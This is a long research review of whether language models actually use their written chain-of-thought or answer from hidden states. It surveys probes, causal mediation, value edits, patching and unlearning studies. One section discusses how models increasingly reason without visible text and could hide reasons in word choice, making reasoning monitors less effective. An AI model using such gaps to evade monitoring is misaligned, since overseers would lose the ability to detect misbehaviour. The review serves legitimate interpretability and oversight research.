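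Direct-answer ability is hard to measure with familiar problems, because models may have memorised the solutions. Greenblatt found that Claude Opus 4.5 answered 80% to 90% of problems from several well-known mathematics collections without reasoning, and that its success was unrelated to their difficulty, which suggests memorisation. Greenblatt therefore drew his 907 competition problems from sources that models were less likely to have memorised, and on these, accuracy fell as difficulty rose. Memorisation may also explain some of the accuracy that other models kept when He and colleagues erased their reasoning chains on MATH-500.

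On the less familiar problems, direct accuracy was 9.7% for Claude 3 Haiku, 20.2% for GPT-4.1, 37.0% for Claude Opus 4 and 45.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. Progress within a family has not always been steady. On the generated arithmetic, OpenAI's models rose from 6.7% with GPT-3.5 to 10.5% with GPT-4 and 15.0% with GPT-4o, then stayed near 16% through GPT-5.1 before reaching 25.0% with GPT-5.2. Accuracy also depends on a model's place in its maker's range, not just its age. Claude Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's cheapest line, scored 12.5% on the arithmetic, while Opus 4.5, from the same generation, scored 46.8%.

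When the prompt repeated the problem five times, Opus 4.5 solved about half of the competition problems that would take a strong high-school competitor three to four minutes. For GPT-6 Astra, released nine months later, the equivalent time is an estimated 15 to 40 minutes. The two figures are only roughly comparable, partly because Opus 4.5 itself estimated the solving times for Greenblatt's problems, but the gap is too large to come entirely from differences in method.

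Multi-hop recall also tests direct answering, because the model must combine facts it has already learned. To name the capital of Chopin's native country, a model has to identify Poland before it can retrieve Warsaw, and without writing it must do both in one pass. If it identifies Poland only in the upper layers, it may have too few layers left to retrieve the second fact. It can also reach the right answer by a shortcut, since texts about Chopin often mention Warsaw. Liang and Pan cite earlier studies that found unwritten reasoning of this kind to be brittle and prone to shortcuts, and others that identified limited depth as the main obstacle. Astra's marked improvement at following chains of look-ups suggests that limited depth is becoming less of an obstacle.

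Researchers at OpenAI connect the trend to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues report that models with lower perplexity after this stage reason better without a chain of thought. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token:

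perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)),

where N is the number of tokens in the test text and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

A plausible reason for the connection is that people often write down a result without the working, as in "after the two refunds, that left $340". A model has to calculate that number in one pass to predict it, so pretraining includes a lot of practice at answering directly. Better prediction then goes with better direct answers, but larger networks and more data also improve both, and a correlation can't show how much each factor contributes. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draganover (2026) collects further evidence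 of a strong correlation and calls on all leading developers to publish their own figures, as OpenAI has.

Wang, Low and colleagues also found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. Looped transformers may be one example. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice, and Ouro-Thinking 2.6B, which runs its 48 layers four times, applying 192 layers per pass. The Information reported that Astra uses the same technique, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. Raschka thinks the report is probably true but attributes most of Astra's success to better data and training methods.

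### What this means for people who read the reasoning

Companies read their models' reasoning to catch misbehaviour, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that this can be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs. It works best on tasks that a model cannot do without writing, and there are fewer of these as models improve. Without writing out their reasoning, the best models in 2025 probably could not work out a plan that would take a person ten minutes, but Astra may be able to. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

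A model that can answer without written reasoning may still write it out, as Astra does. Wang, Low and colleagues call the ability to answer directly an imperfect proxy for how well a reader can monitor a model. They also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what its reasoning text contains. They expect both trends to make more capable models harder to monitor.

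A chain of reasoning can be an unreliable record even when the model needs it. Bürger and colleagues intervened on four Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 models and found cases, at three different levels of necessity, where reading the chain failed to reveal what had influenced the answer. If a model had to write its reasoning, some of the work is in the text, but not necessarily all of it.

Developers could at least report how much their models do without writing. The 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues asked them to evaluate and publish how easily people can monitor their models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the paper. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that under the European Union's code of practice for AI, developers file such a report with the EU's AI Office.

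## How can the answer be readable early and the reasoning still matter?

If a probe can predict the answer before the first reasoning token, the hidden states already contain a signal about the answer, but the probe doesn't show how the model uses it. The model might answer directly from that signal, or the signal might influence the reasoning the model writes, with the answer then coming from the text.

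### Two routes from the question to the answer

A causal diagram of this situation has two routes:

question → hidden states → answer

question → hidden states → written chain → answer

The model can take the direct route because it can still attend to the question when it answers. The other route includes everything that depends on the chain's tokens, including the hidden states computed from them. A probe at the end of the question reads the model's state before either route begins, so even a perfect score is compatible with either. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) uses a similar diagram, with a fourth variable for the long thinking text of reasoning models.

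Causal mediation analysis is a statistical method for separating such routes. Suppose an experimenter changes the question from q to q′. Let p(q, c) be the probability of a chosen answer when the model has question q and chain c in front of it, and let c(q) be the chain it writes for q. Then

total effect = p(q′, c(q′)) − p(q, c(q)),

direct effect = p(q′, c(q)) − p(q, c(q)),

indirect effect = p(q, c(q′)) − p(q, c(q)).

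In the problem A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2, changing the last equation to C = 1 + 3 changes the right answer from 6 to 7. A model that copies its answer from the chain outputs 6 when it is given the new question with the old chain, and 7 when it is given the old question with the new chain. With 7 as the chosen answer, its direct effect is 0 and its indirect effect is 1. A model that ignores the chain and works from the question has a direct effect of 1 and an indirect effect of 0.

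*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) describes the total effect as the sum of the direct and indirect effects. That sum is exact only if the two routes do not interact. For example, a model that outputs 7 only when the question and the chain both support it has a total effect of 1, although its direct and indirect effects are both 0.

Most of the experiments on written reasoning estimate something other than these three quantities.

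| Experiment | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Probe before the chain | How well a signal predicts the answer, with no causal effect |
| New question with the old chain | Direct effect |
| Old question with the new chain | Indirect effect |
| Chain removed or replaced with filler | What the chain's content adds to the direct route |
| Misleading chain | How far false text overrides the direct route |
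| States at the chain's positions replaced with states from a run without a chain | The effect that passes through those states |
| Steering at every token | Total effect of the added direction, by both routes |

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava measured direct and indirect effects by adding a hint to the question, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was B. They studied chains that did not mention the hint. Across three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of questions, the chain written with the professor's hint always made the hinted answer more likely, even after they removed the hint from the question. The indirect effect was larger than the direct one on two of the three sets for Llama-3-8B, while the direct effect was larger on two for Gemma 3 4B. When the hint gave the answer in metadata, the direct effect was generally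 larger. If the chains stated the hinted answer, part of the indirect effect may come from the model copying it.

A model can also use the same internal information whether it reasons in writing or answers directly. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) intervened on a set of internal features and found similar effects in both cases.

### Removing a chain and falsifying it

The following numbers are invented. A model answers the same questions with its own chain, with no chain and with a misleading one.

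| Chain | Accuracy (invented) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 0.90 | |
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Misleading | 0.25 | 0.65 |

Removing the chain lowers accuracy by 0.30, which is what its content added. The misleading chain lowers accuracy by a further 0.35, even though the model has the same question and layers, and so at least as much opportunity to compute as with no chain. Out of 100 questions, the model must answer at least 35 correctly with no chain and wrongly with the misleading one. The further drop therefore comes from the model following false text, not from lost computation. A study that reported only the total drop of 0.65 would make the model's need for its reasoning look more than twice as large as it is.

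The 0.60 shows only how often the model can succeed by the direct route. In normal use, the model may still take many of those answers from its chain of thought.

The measured gain from a chain of thought also depends on how the experimenter obtains the direct answer. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) examined 20 published comparisons and found that 16 did nothing to stop the model from reasoning in writing when asked for the answer alone. They compared this usual method with a stricter one, in which they wrote the opening words of the answer and let the model add only a few more. Of the 36 models tested, the most accurate gained 2.7 percentage points from a chain of thought by the usual method and 16.0 by the stricter one. The choice of method changed which model gained more in about one in five pairs.

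### Four combinations

A model's answer can be easy or hard to decode before it writes its reasoning, and removing the reasoning can reduce accuracy by a little or a lot. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso measured both on the same models and tasks in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, and their results include all four combinations. The table counts decodability as high when the AUC is above 0.9, and the loss as large when accuracy falls by more than 10 percentage points.

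| | Small loss without the chain | Large loss without the chain |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer easy to decode early** | Gemma 2 9B on anachronisms: AUC 0.999; accuracy 87.8% with the chain, 87.4% without | Gemma 2 9B on sports: AUC 0.956; accuracy 89.0% with the chain, 77.8% without |
| **Answer hard to decode early** | Gemma 2 2B on logical deduction: AUC 0.688; accuracy 62.2% with the chain, 62.4% without | Qwen2.5 3B on logical deduction: AUC 0.690; accuracy 83.2% with the chain, 72.4% without |

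The anachronism result fits the representational account best. The model can answer most of the questions in one forward pass, and writing out its reasoning adds almost nothing to accuracy. Even so, a misleading chain of thought can override a correct early answer, as it did for more than half of the answers about anachronisms. In these cases the model can reach the answer without written reasoning, but it gives the written reasoning more weight.

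Qwen2.5 3B's result on logical deduction fits the computational account. Little of the answer can be probed from the hidden states before the chain of thought begins, and the model does better when it can write out its reasoning.

Gemma 2 2B answered about 62% of the logic questions correctly either way, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If its answers are partly luck, a probe can find little in advance, because the answer depends partly on which tokens the model randomly samples.

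The sports result, which looks the most puzzling, would occur if the model's first guess usually matched its final answer and reasoning sometimes corrected that guess. Gemma's accuracy rose by 11.2 points, so reasoning must have changed at least 11.2% of its answers.

A readable signal may also need further processing before the model can use it. In arithmetic problems, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* found that linear probes could decode information about carried digits at the prompt, during the chain and at the answer. But the model's preferred answer kept changing, and usually became stably correct only near the end of the chain.

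Some of the apparent loss on sports questions may come from how the reasoning was removed. Replacing the chain with "..." changed 52% of a sample of Gemma 2 9B's correct answers. The model's overall scores imply that it could answer at least 75% of the questions it got right after reasoning without any reasoning, so removing the steps should have changed no more than about a quarter of those answers. The sample contained only 50 questions, but the difference is too large to be mainly chance, so the ellipsis itself probably changed some answers.

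### When an average combines easy and hard questions

Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard. In this invented example, a probe predicts the model's answers to the easy questions with 95% accuracy, and removing the written reasoning lowers the model's accuracy on them by 2 percentage points. On the hard questions, the probe is 35% accurate and the drop is 58 points. Over the whole test, the probe is 65% accurate and the drop is 30 points. These averages wrongly suggest that the model has partly formed each answer in advance, which doesn't describe either half.

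In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) found that Gemma 2 9B followed errors in its written reasoning much more often on some tasks than on others. They took reasoning chains that had led the model to the right answer, falsified one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. Across 21,238 continuations, the model followed the error to a wrong answer 27.8% of the time. The rate was 3.9% on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Within MMLU, it ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts.

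The type of error explains little of this. Changing numbers misled the model in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K but 64.5% on a harder arithmetic task. The labels were less reliable for BIG-Bench Hard. People who checked a random sample found that the model followed the error in 24% of cases, compared with 44% under the original labels. This did not change the order of the three tests.

Jia and Mu conclude that written reasoning is "decorative" on easy tasks and "load-bearing" on hard ones, but results on GSM8K don't support the first claim. Llama-3.1-8B followed the planted error in only 12.4% of GSM8K continuations, yet Mehrafarin and colleagues found that it solved fewer than one in ten GSM8K questions without a chain of thought. The model evidently needs to write its working, but after a false step it can still write the right value and continue from there.

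A probe of Gemma's hidden states predicted with 79.4% accuracy whether the model would ignore the error. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been 12.2 percentage points less accurate. Steering along a single probe direction changed the model's behaviour in none of 726 cases where it had ignored the error. Steering along eight directions changed it in 14 of 57 cases where the model had followed the error. The behaviour was therefore much easier to predict from the hidden states than to change by steering them.

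### Equal decodability, different reliance

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, combined probes with damage to the chain in three models. They used 100 examples each of GSM8K, PrOntoQA's logic puzzles and a task called Dyck-n, in which the model names the next closing bracket in a nested sequence. They falsified one step, deleted all the later ones and measured the margin by which the model favoured the right answer:

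LD = (score of the right answer − highest score of any other token) / S,

NLDD = 100 × (LD_clean − LD_corrupt) / |LD_clean|,

where S is the typical spread of the model's output scores. An NLDD of 0 means that the damage had no effect, and 100 means that the right answer lost its whole lead. A negative value means that its lead grew.

| Model | Probe accuracy, PrOntoQA | NLDD, PrOntoQA | NLDD, GSM8K |
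|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.8% | 20.6 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 91.7% | 84.3 | 96.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91.7% | −52.5 | 61.5 |

The PrOntoQA probes predicted the final answer, true or false, from hidden states at the ends of reasoning steps. They did equally well in all three models, although the models responded very differently to the damage. The probe scores therefore didn't show how much each model relied on its text. The scores are so close that they may partly reflect a cue in the puzzles themselves.

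Gemma answered 99% of the PrOntoQA questions correctly, and damaging its chain of reasoning increased the margin by which it favored the right answer. Ye and colleagues infer that the reasoning interfered with an answer the model had already computed. But they compared a complete true chain with a shortened false one, so the model may have done better because it had less text. Testing a shortened true chain would separate the effect of removing text from the effect of corrupting it.

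On the bracket task, a probe recovered the nesting depth from Gemma's hidden states with 82% accuracy, while the model got none of the answers right. The researchers conclude that the model has correct internal information but fails to use it. However, the chain of thought states the depth at every step, so the probe could have detected information that came from the text. Depth also does not determine which kind of bracket comes next.

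According to the paper's abstract, influence peaks 70% to 85% of the way through the chain, and later steps add little or do harm. The detailed results are less uniform. For Llama and DeepSeek on PrOntoQA, influence peaked at the last of 16 steps, so there was no later reasoning to discard.

### Training with and without written steps

In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer transformers from scratch on facts about 1,000 invented entities. For each task, one model was trained to give only the answer, and an identical one was trained to write the intermediate facts first. The test questions combined facts that the models had seen individually, but the entities in them had never appeared in training examples that combined facts.

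| Task | Accuracy, answer only | Accuracy, written steps first | Written steps correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the largest or smallest of three values | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Sort three entities by value | 0.18 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Follow two relations in turn | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Find the entity that meets two conditions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.93 |

These models were trained separately, so the differences between them include what they learned from the reasoning steps in training as well as their use of the text at test time. With less training data, the comparison model that wrote its reasoning steps reached half of its final accuracy after about 16,000 training steps, and the answer-only model after about 120,000. In the last task, the model usually listed the right candidates but could not pick out the one they had in common.

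On the comparison task, the answer gradually became easier to decode in later layers of the answer-only model. In the model that wrote steps, probes could decode it at every layer. Pengmei and colleagues say this is because the written values were already in the context, which would mean they probed the model after it wrote the steps. But in their appendix they describe probing at the end of the question, before the steps, so it is unclear when they probed.

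They also replaced individual hidden states with states from a run on an altered question. In the answer-only models, the replacements did the most damage in roughly the first seven layers, although the answer was easiest to decode near the last layer. So the layer where a probe best decodes the answer can differ from the layer where the answer depends most on a single state. In the models that wrote steps, no single state had a clear effect on comparison or sorting, but states in the middle and upper layers mattered for following relations.

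Partway through training, these models often gave the right answer after a wrong trace, but this mismatch later disappeared. The researchers interpret it as a sign that the models had temporarily found a shortcut to the answer. Some of the mismatches could have a simpler explanation, which is that the error in the trace didn't affect the answer. For example, if three people's heights are 65, 72 and 68 and the model writes the last as 67, the trace counts as wrong, but comparing the written numbers still identifies the tallest person.

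### Is it a fault to ignore a flawed chain?

Under many tests, a model's reasoning counts as unfaithful if the model reaches the right answer despite false text. nostalgebraist (2024), in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, argues that giving the right answer can be the better behaviour. In the post's thought experiment, a machine takes over your voice and makes you say that Paris is in France and that everyone in France speaks Italian. It then makes you begin the sentence "The language most commonly spoken in Paris is..." and lets you choose the last word. "French" would be true, even though "Italian" would be consistent with what you were made to say. A model with a falsified chain is in much the same position, because it would not have written the false text itself. Cox and colleagues likewise suggest that giving the correct answer is perhaps preferable, even though it counts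 as unfaithful.

nostalgebraist also objects to the definition behind these tests, which asks whether the answer depends on the chain alone. On an easy question, one forward pass may settle the answer, and the chain may then report the reasons accurately without affecting the result. A model could also depend entirely on its text while hiding its real reasons in the choice of words.

The reply comes from people who want to use the written reasoning as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 papers from the preceding year that used CoT also treated it as a way to interpret models, including 16 of the 42 medical papers. A doctor who reads the reasoning behind a diagnosis wants errors in the text to reveal errors in the conclusion. If the model would reach the same diagnosis regardless of the text, the doctor may reject a correct diagnosis because of a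 faulty step, or accept a wrong one because the steps look sound. Lanham and colleagues add that when reasoning does not change the answer, there is no strong reason to expect it to be faithful.

How much this matters depends on the task. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI CoT reasoning is often unfaithful* points out that findings of unfaithfulness often involve reasoning simple enough for one forward pass, such as noticing a hint. They are weaker evidence about plans that a model can work out only in writing. METR's experiments in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) suggest that the text might contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice.

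Zaman and Srivastava argue that many omissions reflect incomplete reporting. When a professor's hint changed Gemma 3 4B's answer, there was a nearly 90% chance that at least one of 16 sampled chains would mention it. This is more reassuring for a developer who can sample many chains than for a user who sees only one.

Answering "French" is fine if the aim is a true answer, but it shows that the preceding text did not determine the answer. That matters to anyone relying on the text as an explanation. The answer also shows that the model can answer this question directly, though it might still have used a true chain of reasoning that it wrote itself.

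## Which experiments tell the two accounts apart?

An experiment reveals more about where a model's answer came from if each possible source would lead to a different answer. In the problem A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2, a researcher could make the written steps point to 7 and the hidden states to 8, while the question still gives 6. The model's output is then evidence of which source it used. Damaging the chain of thought and checking whether the answer stays the same does not reveal the source.

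### Changing one value in the text

In a value edit, the researcher changes one intermediate result, deletes everything after it and has the model continue. Changing "C = 3" to "C = 4" changes the answer implied by the written steps from 6 to 7. Many kinds of damage could stop the model from answering 6, but they would rarely make it answer 7.

Zhu and colleagues made 9,999 such edits to multiplications of two four-digit numbers. They had trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters to write out the working digit by digit, and they calculated the answer each edit implied. The model gave that answer in 7,383 cases (74%). For example, when they changed a carried digit from 2 to 4 in 8493 × 7, the model wrote 59,471 instead of 59,451.

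The other 2,616 cases do not all count against the computational account. In 767, the model added the partial results incorrectly, which could also happen without an edit. In 1,291, it took a shortcut. In one, while multiplying 7967 by 1,000, it adjusted the next digit to fit a false carry but still wrote the correct product, apparently by copying 7967. That part of the working had no effect on the product, although the model could not solve problems of this size without a chain.

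*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk et al., 2026) used value edits to test 12 general-purpose models. Each model filled in a structured record, then gave a verdict that followed from the record by a fixed rule. In a chemistry grading task, for example, the record is a list of true/false criteria, and the verdict is a score based on the points attached to them. The researchers edited the record and asked for the verdict again. The table shows how often the verdicts of the two largest models agreed with the record.

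| Task and record | Llama-3.1-70B: own record, edited record | Qwen3-235B: own record, edited record |
|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers, list of criteria | 70%, 77% | 83%, 83% |
| Checking claims, answers to sub-questions | 81%, 74% | 45%, 12% |
| Checking statements against a table, database query | 47%, 64% | 66%, 77% |
| Predicting a program's output, trace of its variables | 60%, 47% | 74%, 17% |

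Qwen3-235B followed the edited criteria when grading but rarely followed an edited program trace. The program was still in the prompt, so the model may have ignored the edits because it could work out the output directly from the source. Size alone does not explain the result, because larger Llama models followed edited traces more often than smaller ones did.

A model might also read the edited record but misapply the rule. To test this, Somov and colleagues had eight of the smaller models pass the record to a software tool that applied the rule. The difference between agreement before the edit and agreement both before and after it mostly fell below 3 percentage points. They conclude that much of the original difference arose because the models had difficulty applying the rule. But passing on an edited record is close to copying it, so the models may still have ignored the edits when they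 reached verdicts themselves. For the program traces, the researchers conclude that the models had bypassed the text.

The models followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. This comparison is uneven because the researchers could make corrections only where a model's record was already wrong, and those questions were probably harder.

### Changing the text and the hidden states separately

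A value edit changes both the words and the hidden states, whereas a crossed experiment changes each while holding the other fixed. In the example, a researcher could run the model on another question, with C = 1 + 4, whose answer is 8, and copy the hidden states from the positions just after that question's equations into the original run. The researcher would then supply either the true steps "C = 3, B = 5" or the false steps "C = 4, B = 6" and let the model complete "A =".

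The copied states might contain the value of C and not the answer, and the model could then calculate 8 from C = 5. A second source question, with A = 4 + B, B = 1 + C and C = 1 + 2, would help to rule this out, because its answer is also 8 but its C is 3, as in the original question. If states from both source questions lead the model to 8, they probably carried the answer.

No published study seems to test every combination of early answer and written steps. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* steers every generated token and suggests stopping the steering before the phrase that states the answer. That would remove the steering's direct effect on the answer, but it could still change the written reasoning.

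In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) came closer by changing the text and the hidden states of the same written steps. They gave two Qwen3 models lists of facts about invented entities and had them follow two to six links, naming the entity at each step. For each step, they changed one fact so that the step would name a different entity and lead to a different, known answer. They then copied the hidden states at that entity's name into the original run, where the text still gave the original name.

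| Change made to Qwen3-4B's run | Predicted new answer |
|---|---|
| Different name in the text | 88.2% |
| States of the written step copied, layer 8 of 36 | 76.9% |
| States of the underlying fact in the question copied | 83% |
| Same states copied to a random position | 11.3% |

These results are strong evidence that the model used its written steps on this task. Qwen3-1.7B relied on them less, and the rate for copied states fell from 68% with two links to 30% with six. Because both models kept writing after the change, a copied state could affect the answer both directly and through the later steps.

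The researchers conclude that text edits overstate the model's reliance on its steps, by 11.4 percentage points on matched items. The difference may instead come from the limits of patching. A patch at layer 8 leaves the original name in the layers below, where later positions can still attend to it. Even patching the fact in the question, on which the step itself depends, produced the predicted answer only 83% of the time, so the lower rate from patching does not show that the 88.2% from text edits is too high.

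*Bypassing the Rationale* reports much less reliance on the text. The study replaces the chain's hidden states one layer at a time and compares the effect with that of its placebo patches. For each layer, the CoT Mediation Index (CMI) is

CMI = max(0, D_chain − D_control) / (D_chain + D_control),

where each D is a drop in the log-probability of the answer. Drops of 0.6 and 0.2 would give a CMI of 0.5. The researchers set the index to zero when both drops are tiny, and they limit how small the denominator can be. They used StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several pieces of general knowledge.

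| Model | Mean CMI | Share of layers with an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-mini-MoE-instruct | 0.123 | 27.0% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.082 | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.056 | 8.2% |
| DialoGPT-large | 0.014 | 1.9% |
| Phi-4 | 0.007 | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.000 | 0% |

Qwen3-4B has an index of zero here, yet its answers followed about three quarters of the patched steps in Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's experiment. The difference between the tasks probably explains much of this contrast, since a model may be able to answer a general-knowledge question directly but has to trace links between invented entities through the prompt.

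The index is also hard to interpret. DialoGPT-large, an older conversational model, scored higher than Qwen3-8B, which suggests that the index does not simply measure how well a model uses its reasoning. The researchers warn that a model with a low score may still have used the text, by reading it in lower layers and moving the information to other positions. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's results are consistent with this, since their patches to Qwen3-4B stopped working by layer 20.

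### Keeping the text but changing the stored states

After "C = 3", the hidden states may already contain the value of B. To test whether later steps use such unstated results, a researcher can keep the text but recompute its hidden states in a different context. Levy and colleagues explain that the same tokens in the same context would recreate the same states.

In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to divide their reasoning into blocks and write a short summary after each one. The model then loses access to the block but keeps the summary's hidden states, which it computed while the block was still visible. For comparison, the researchers discarded these states after each summary and recomputed them from the question and the summaries alone. This left the words of each summary unchanged, but Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 66.1% to 50.8%.

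The model therefore seems to have used information that its summaries did not state. This counts against the idea that only the words matter, but it does not favour the representational account, because the extra information came from reasoning that the model had written out. Some of the loss may also come from unfamiliar input, since the model had trained only with summaries whose states reflected the full block.

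The researchers also planted a random five-digit code in one block. In Qwen3-8B, a probe identified 65% of the digits from the states of that block's summary and 27% from those of the next summary, which had no direct access to the block. Guessing would identify 10%. The code was irrelevant to the problem, so this experiment shows that the states can carry unstated information but not that the model uses it.

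The reverse experiment keeps the stored states and hides the text. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) describes how to block later positions from attending to a passage while leaving its stored keys and values unchanged. A control blocks attention to an unrelated passage of equal length in the same way. Hiding a passage late does not remove information that other positions have already taken from it. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) reports that stored states hold conclusions the model has already drawn, concentrated on delimiters, the tokens that separate parts of a text.

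In the example, a researcher could hide the three equations once the model has written "C = 3", keep all the other stored states, and ask for the value of each variable. If the model can still give A, those states probably held the answer. If it can give B but not A, the states held one result beyond what was written, as the external-memory possibility implies. If it can give only C, the states held no usable result beyond C.

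If the stored states contained a copy of the equations, the model could calculate B after the equations were hidden, which would spoil this test. Adding the line "Correction: C = 4" would help to detect this. The model would then get B = 6 if it used the copied equation, but still B = 5 if it used a stored result.

We found no study that has run this test on a chain of thought. Mehrafarin and colleagues ran a related experiment, moving single hidden states from a chain into a prompt that didn't include the chain's text. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, states taken from verbs led to the right answer 42% of the time, compared with 19% for states taken from the results of calculations and 13% for states taken from the numbers that went into them. If the moved states had mainly supplied stored results, the states taken from results should have led to the right answer more often.

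### Predictions for the example

The table gives the predicted answers for the problem with A, B and C. "States point to 8" means the researcher has copied in states from a question whose answer is 8.

| Experiment | Representational account | Computational account | External memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text changed to "C = 4", model continues | A = 6 | A = 7 | A = 7 |
| States point to 8, text "C = 3, B = 5" | A = 8 | A = 6 | A = 6 |
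| States point to 8, text "C = 4, B = 6" | A = 8 | A = 7 | A = 7 |
| Equations hidden after "C = 3", stored states kept | A = 6 | C = 3 only | C = 3 and B = 5 |
| Equations hidden after "C = 3", states recomputed without them | C = 3 only | C = 3 only | C = 3 only |

Editing a value in the written reasoning is not enough on its own to tell the two accounts apart. If the model answers 7, as the edited text implies, its hidden states may have already encoded 6 before it followed the text. If it answers 6, it may have recalculated the answer from the question.

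Copying in new states before the chain is also inconclusive on its own. If the answer stays at 6, the model may have relied on the text, or the copied states may never have carried an answer. The researcher can check for the second possibility by making the same change and asking for a direct answer. If that answer is not 8, the experiment cannot test the representational account.

Together, the value edit and the copied states can distinguish the representational account from the other two. If the model follows the edited text and the copied states have no effect, its answer came from the written steps. If it answers 8 regardless of the text, it expressed an answer already in its hidden states. If both changes affect the answer, the model uses both sources.

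This pair cannot distinguish the computational account from external memory, because both make the same predictions. Hiding the equations can distinguish them, but a result that the model uses when the equations are hidden may go unused in a normal run. A study of external memory would therefore also need the value edit, to show that the model normally takes values from the text.

### Varying the number of steps

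To test whether the written tokens supply serial computation, a researcher can vary how many sequential steps a problem requires and measure accuracy with and without a chain of thought. If the model needs the tokens for serial steps, accuracy without the chain should fall as the number of steps grows, while accuracy with it stays high. If the model already has the answer before it writes, the two accuracies should stay close.

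Longer problems usually require more facts too, so accuracy could drop because the model lacks one of them. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) avoids this by giving all the facts in the prompt, as short Python functions that call one another. For example, lamp(x) is x + 2, door(x) is lamp(x) + 3 and bell(x) is door(x) + 1, so bell(4) is 10. Accuracy on direct answers was between 0.88 and 1.00 for one function, at most 0.52 for a chain of four and at most 0.15 for a chain of eight.

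Listing the functions in the order of the calls changed direct accuracy by at most 0.09 on average, so finding the right functions was not the main obstacle. On chains of eight, working through one function at a time was more accurate than covering several in each call. However, a network could add 2, 3 and 1 in any order, so tasks with a known ceiling are better for showing a limit on all transformers.

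Some researchers have varied the number of internal steps rather than written steps. *SanSi* (2026) tested a looped model on puzzles in which each person states that another lies or tells the truth. The model kept at least 75% accuracy on puzzles of up to 3 steps with one loop, 6 with two and 11 with four, although it had trained on puzzles of at most 8 steps. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026), a model that repeats its computation could trace N links in a network only if it had at least N internal steps. With one step fewer, its accuracy fell to chance. With enough steps, it could trace up to 8 links but failed at 10. In both models, extra internal steps made longer problems solvable, as written steps might otherwise have done.

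The puzzles used for SanSi contain one irrelevant step for every relevant one, so harder puzzles are also longer. A stricter test would keep the total number of statements fixed and vary only how many are relevant.

Direct answers also need tight length limits. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) caps direct answers at 32 tokens on two of its tests, and acknowledges that generating m tokens takes m forward passes. A model could write out intermediate steps such as "C = 3, B = 5, A = 6" well within that cap.

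### Removing a step's knowledge from the weights

A model may still recall a fact from its weights after the fact is deleted from the text. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore altered the weights. They tested four models of up to 8 billion parameters on four sets of multiple-choice questions. For each sentence in a chain of thought, they trained a copy of the model to make that sentence less likely, changing only part of the feed-forward blocks. They then asked the copy for a direct answer.

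A chain counted as faithful, meaning that it stated knowledge the model used internally, if unlearning any one of its sentences changed the answer. Between 22% and 71% of chains met this test, depending on the model and question set. In 12 of the 16 combinations, unlearning changed more answers than inserting a mistake into the text did.

Unlearning barely affected the models' accuracy on MMLU, and the copies matched the originals' answers on about 95–99% of other questions from the same set. Small side effects can still add up, because unlearning each sentence gives the answer another chance to change. If unlearning a sentence altered 3% of unrelated answers, a chain of five sentences would pass the test by accident about 14% of the time.

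Tutek and colleagues found that answers changed more often when unlearning was more thorough, which they take as a sign that the chains of thought were generally faithful. But heavier training could also produce this pattern by causing more side effects.

This method cannot show whether a model needs its written steps, because the copies answered without writing any and the researchers used only questions that the original model answered the same way with and without a chain. On those questions, a changed answer suggests that the chain expressed knowledge the model also uses when it answers directly, which is closer to the representational account.

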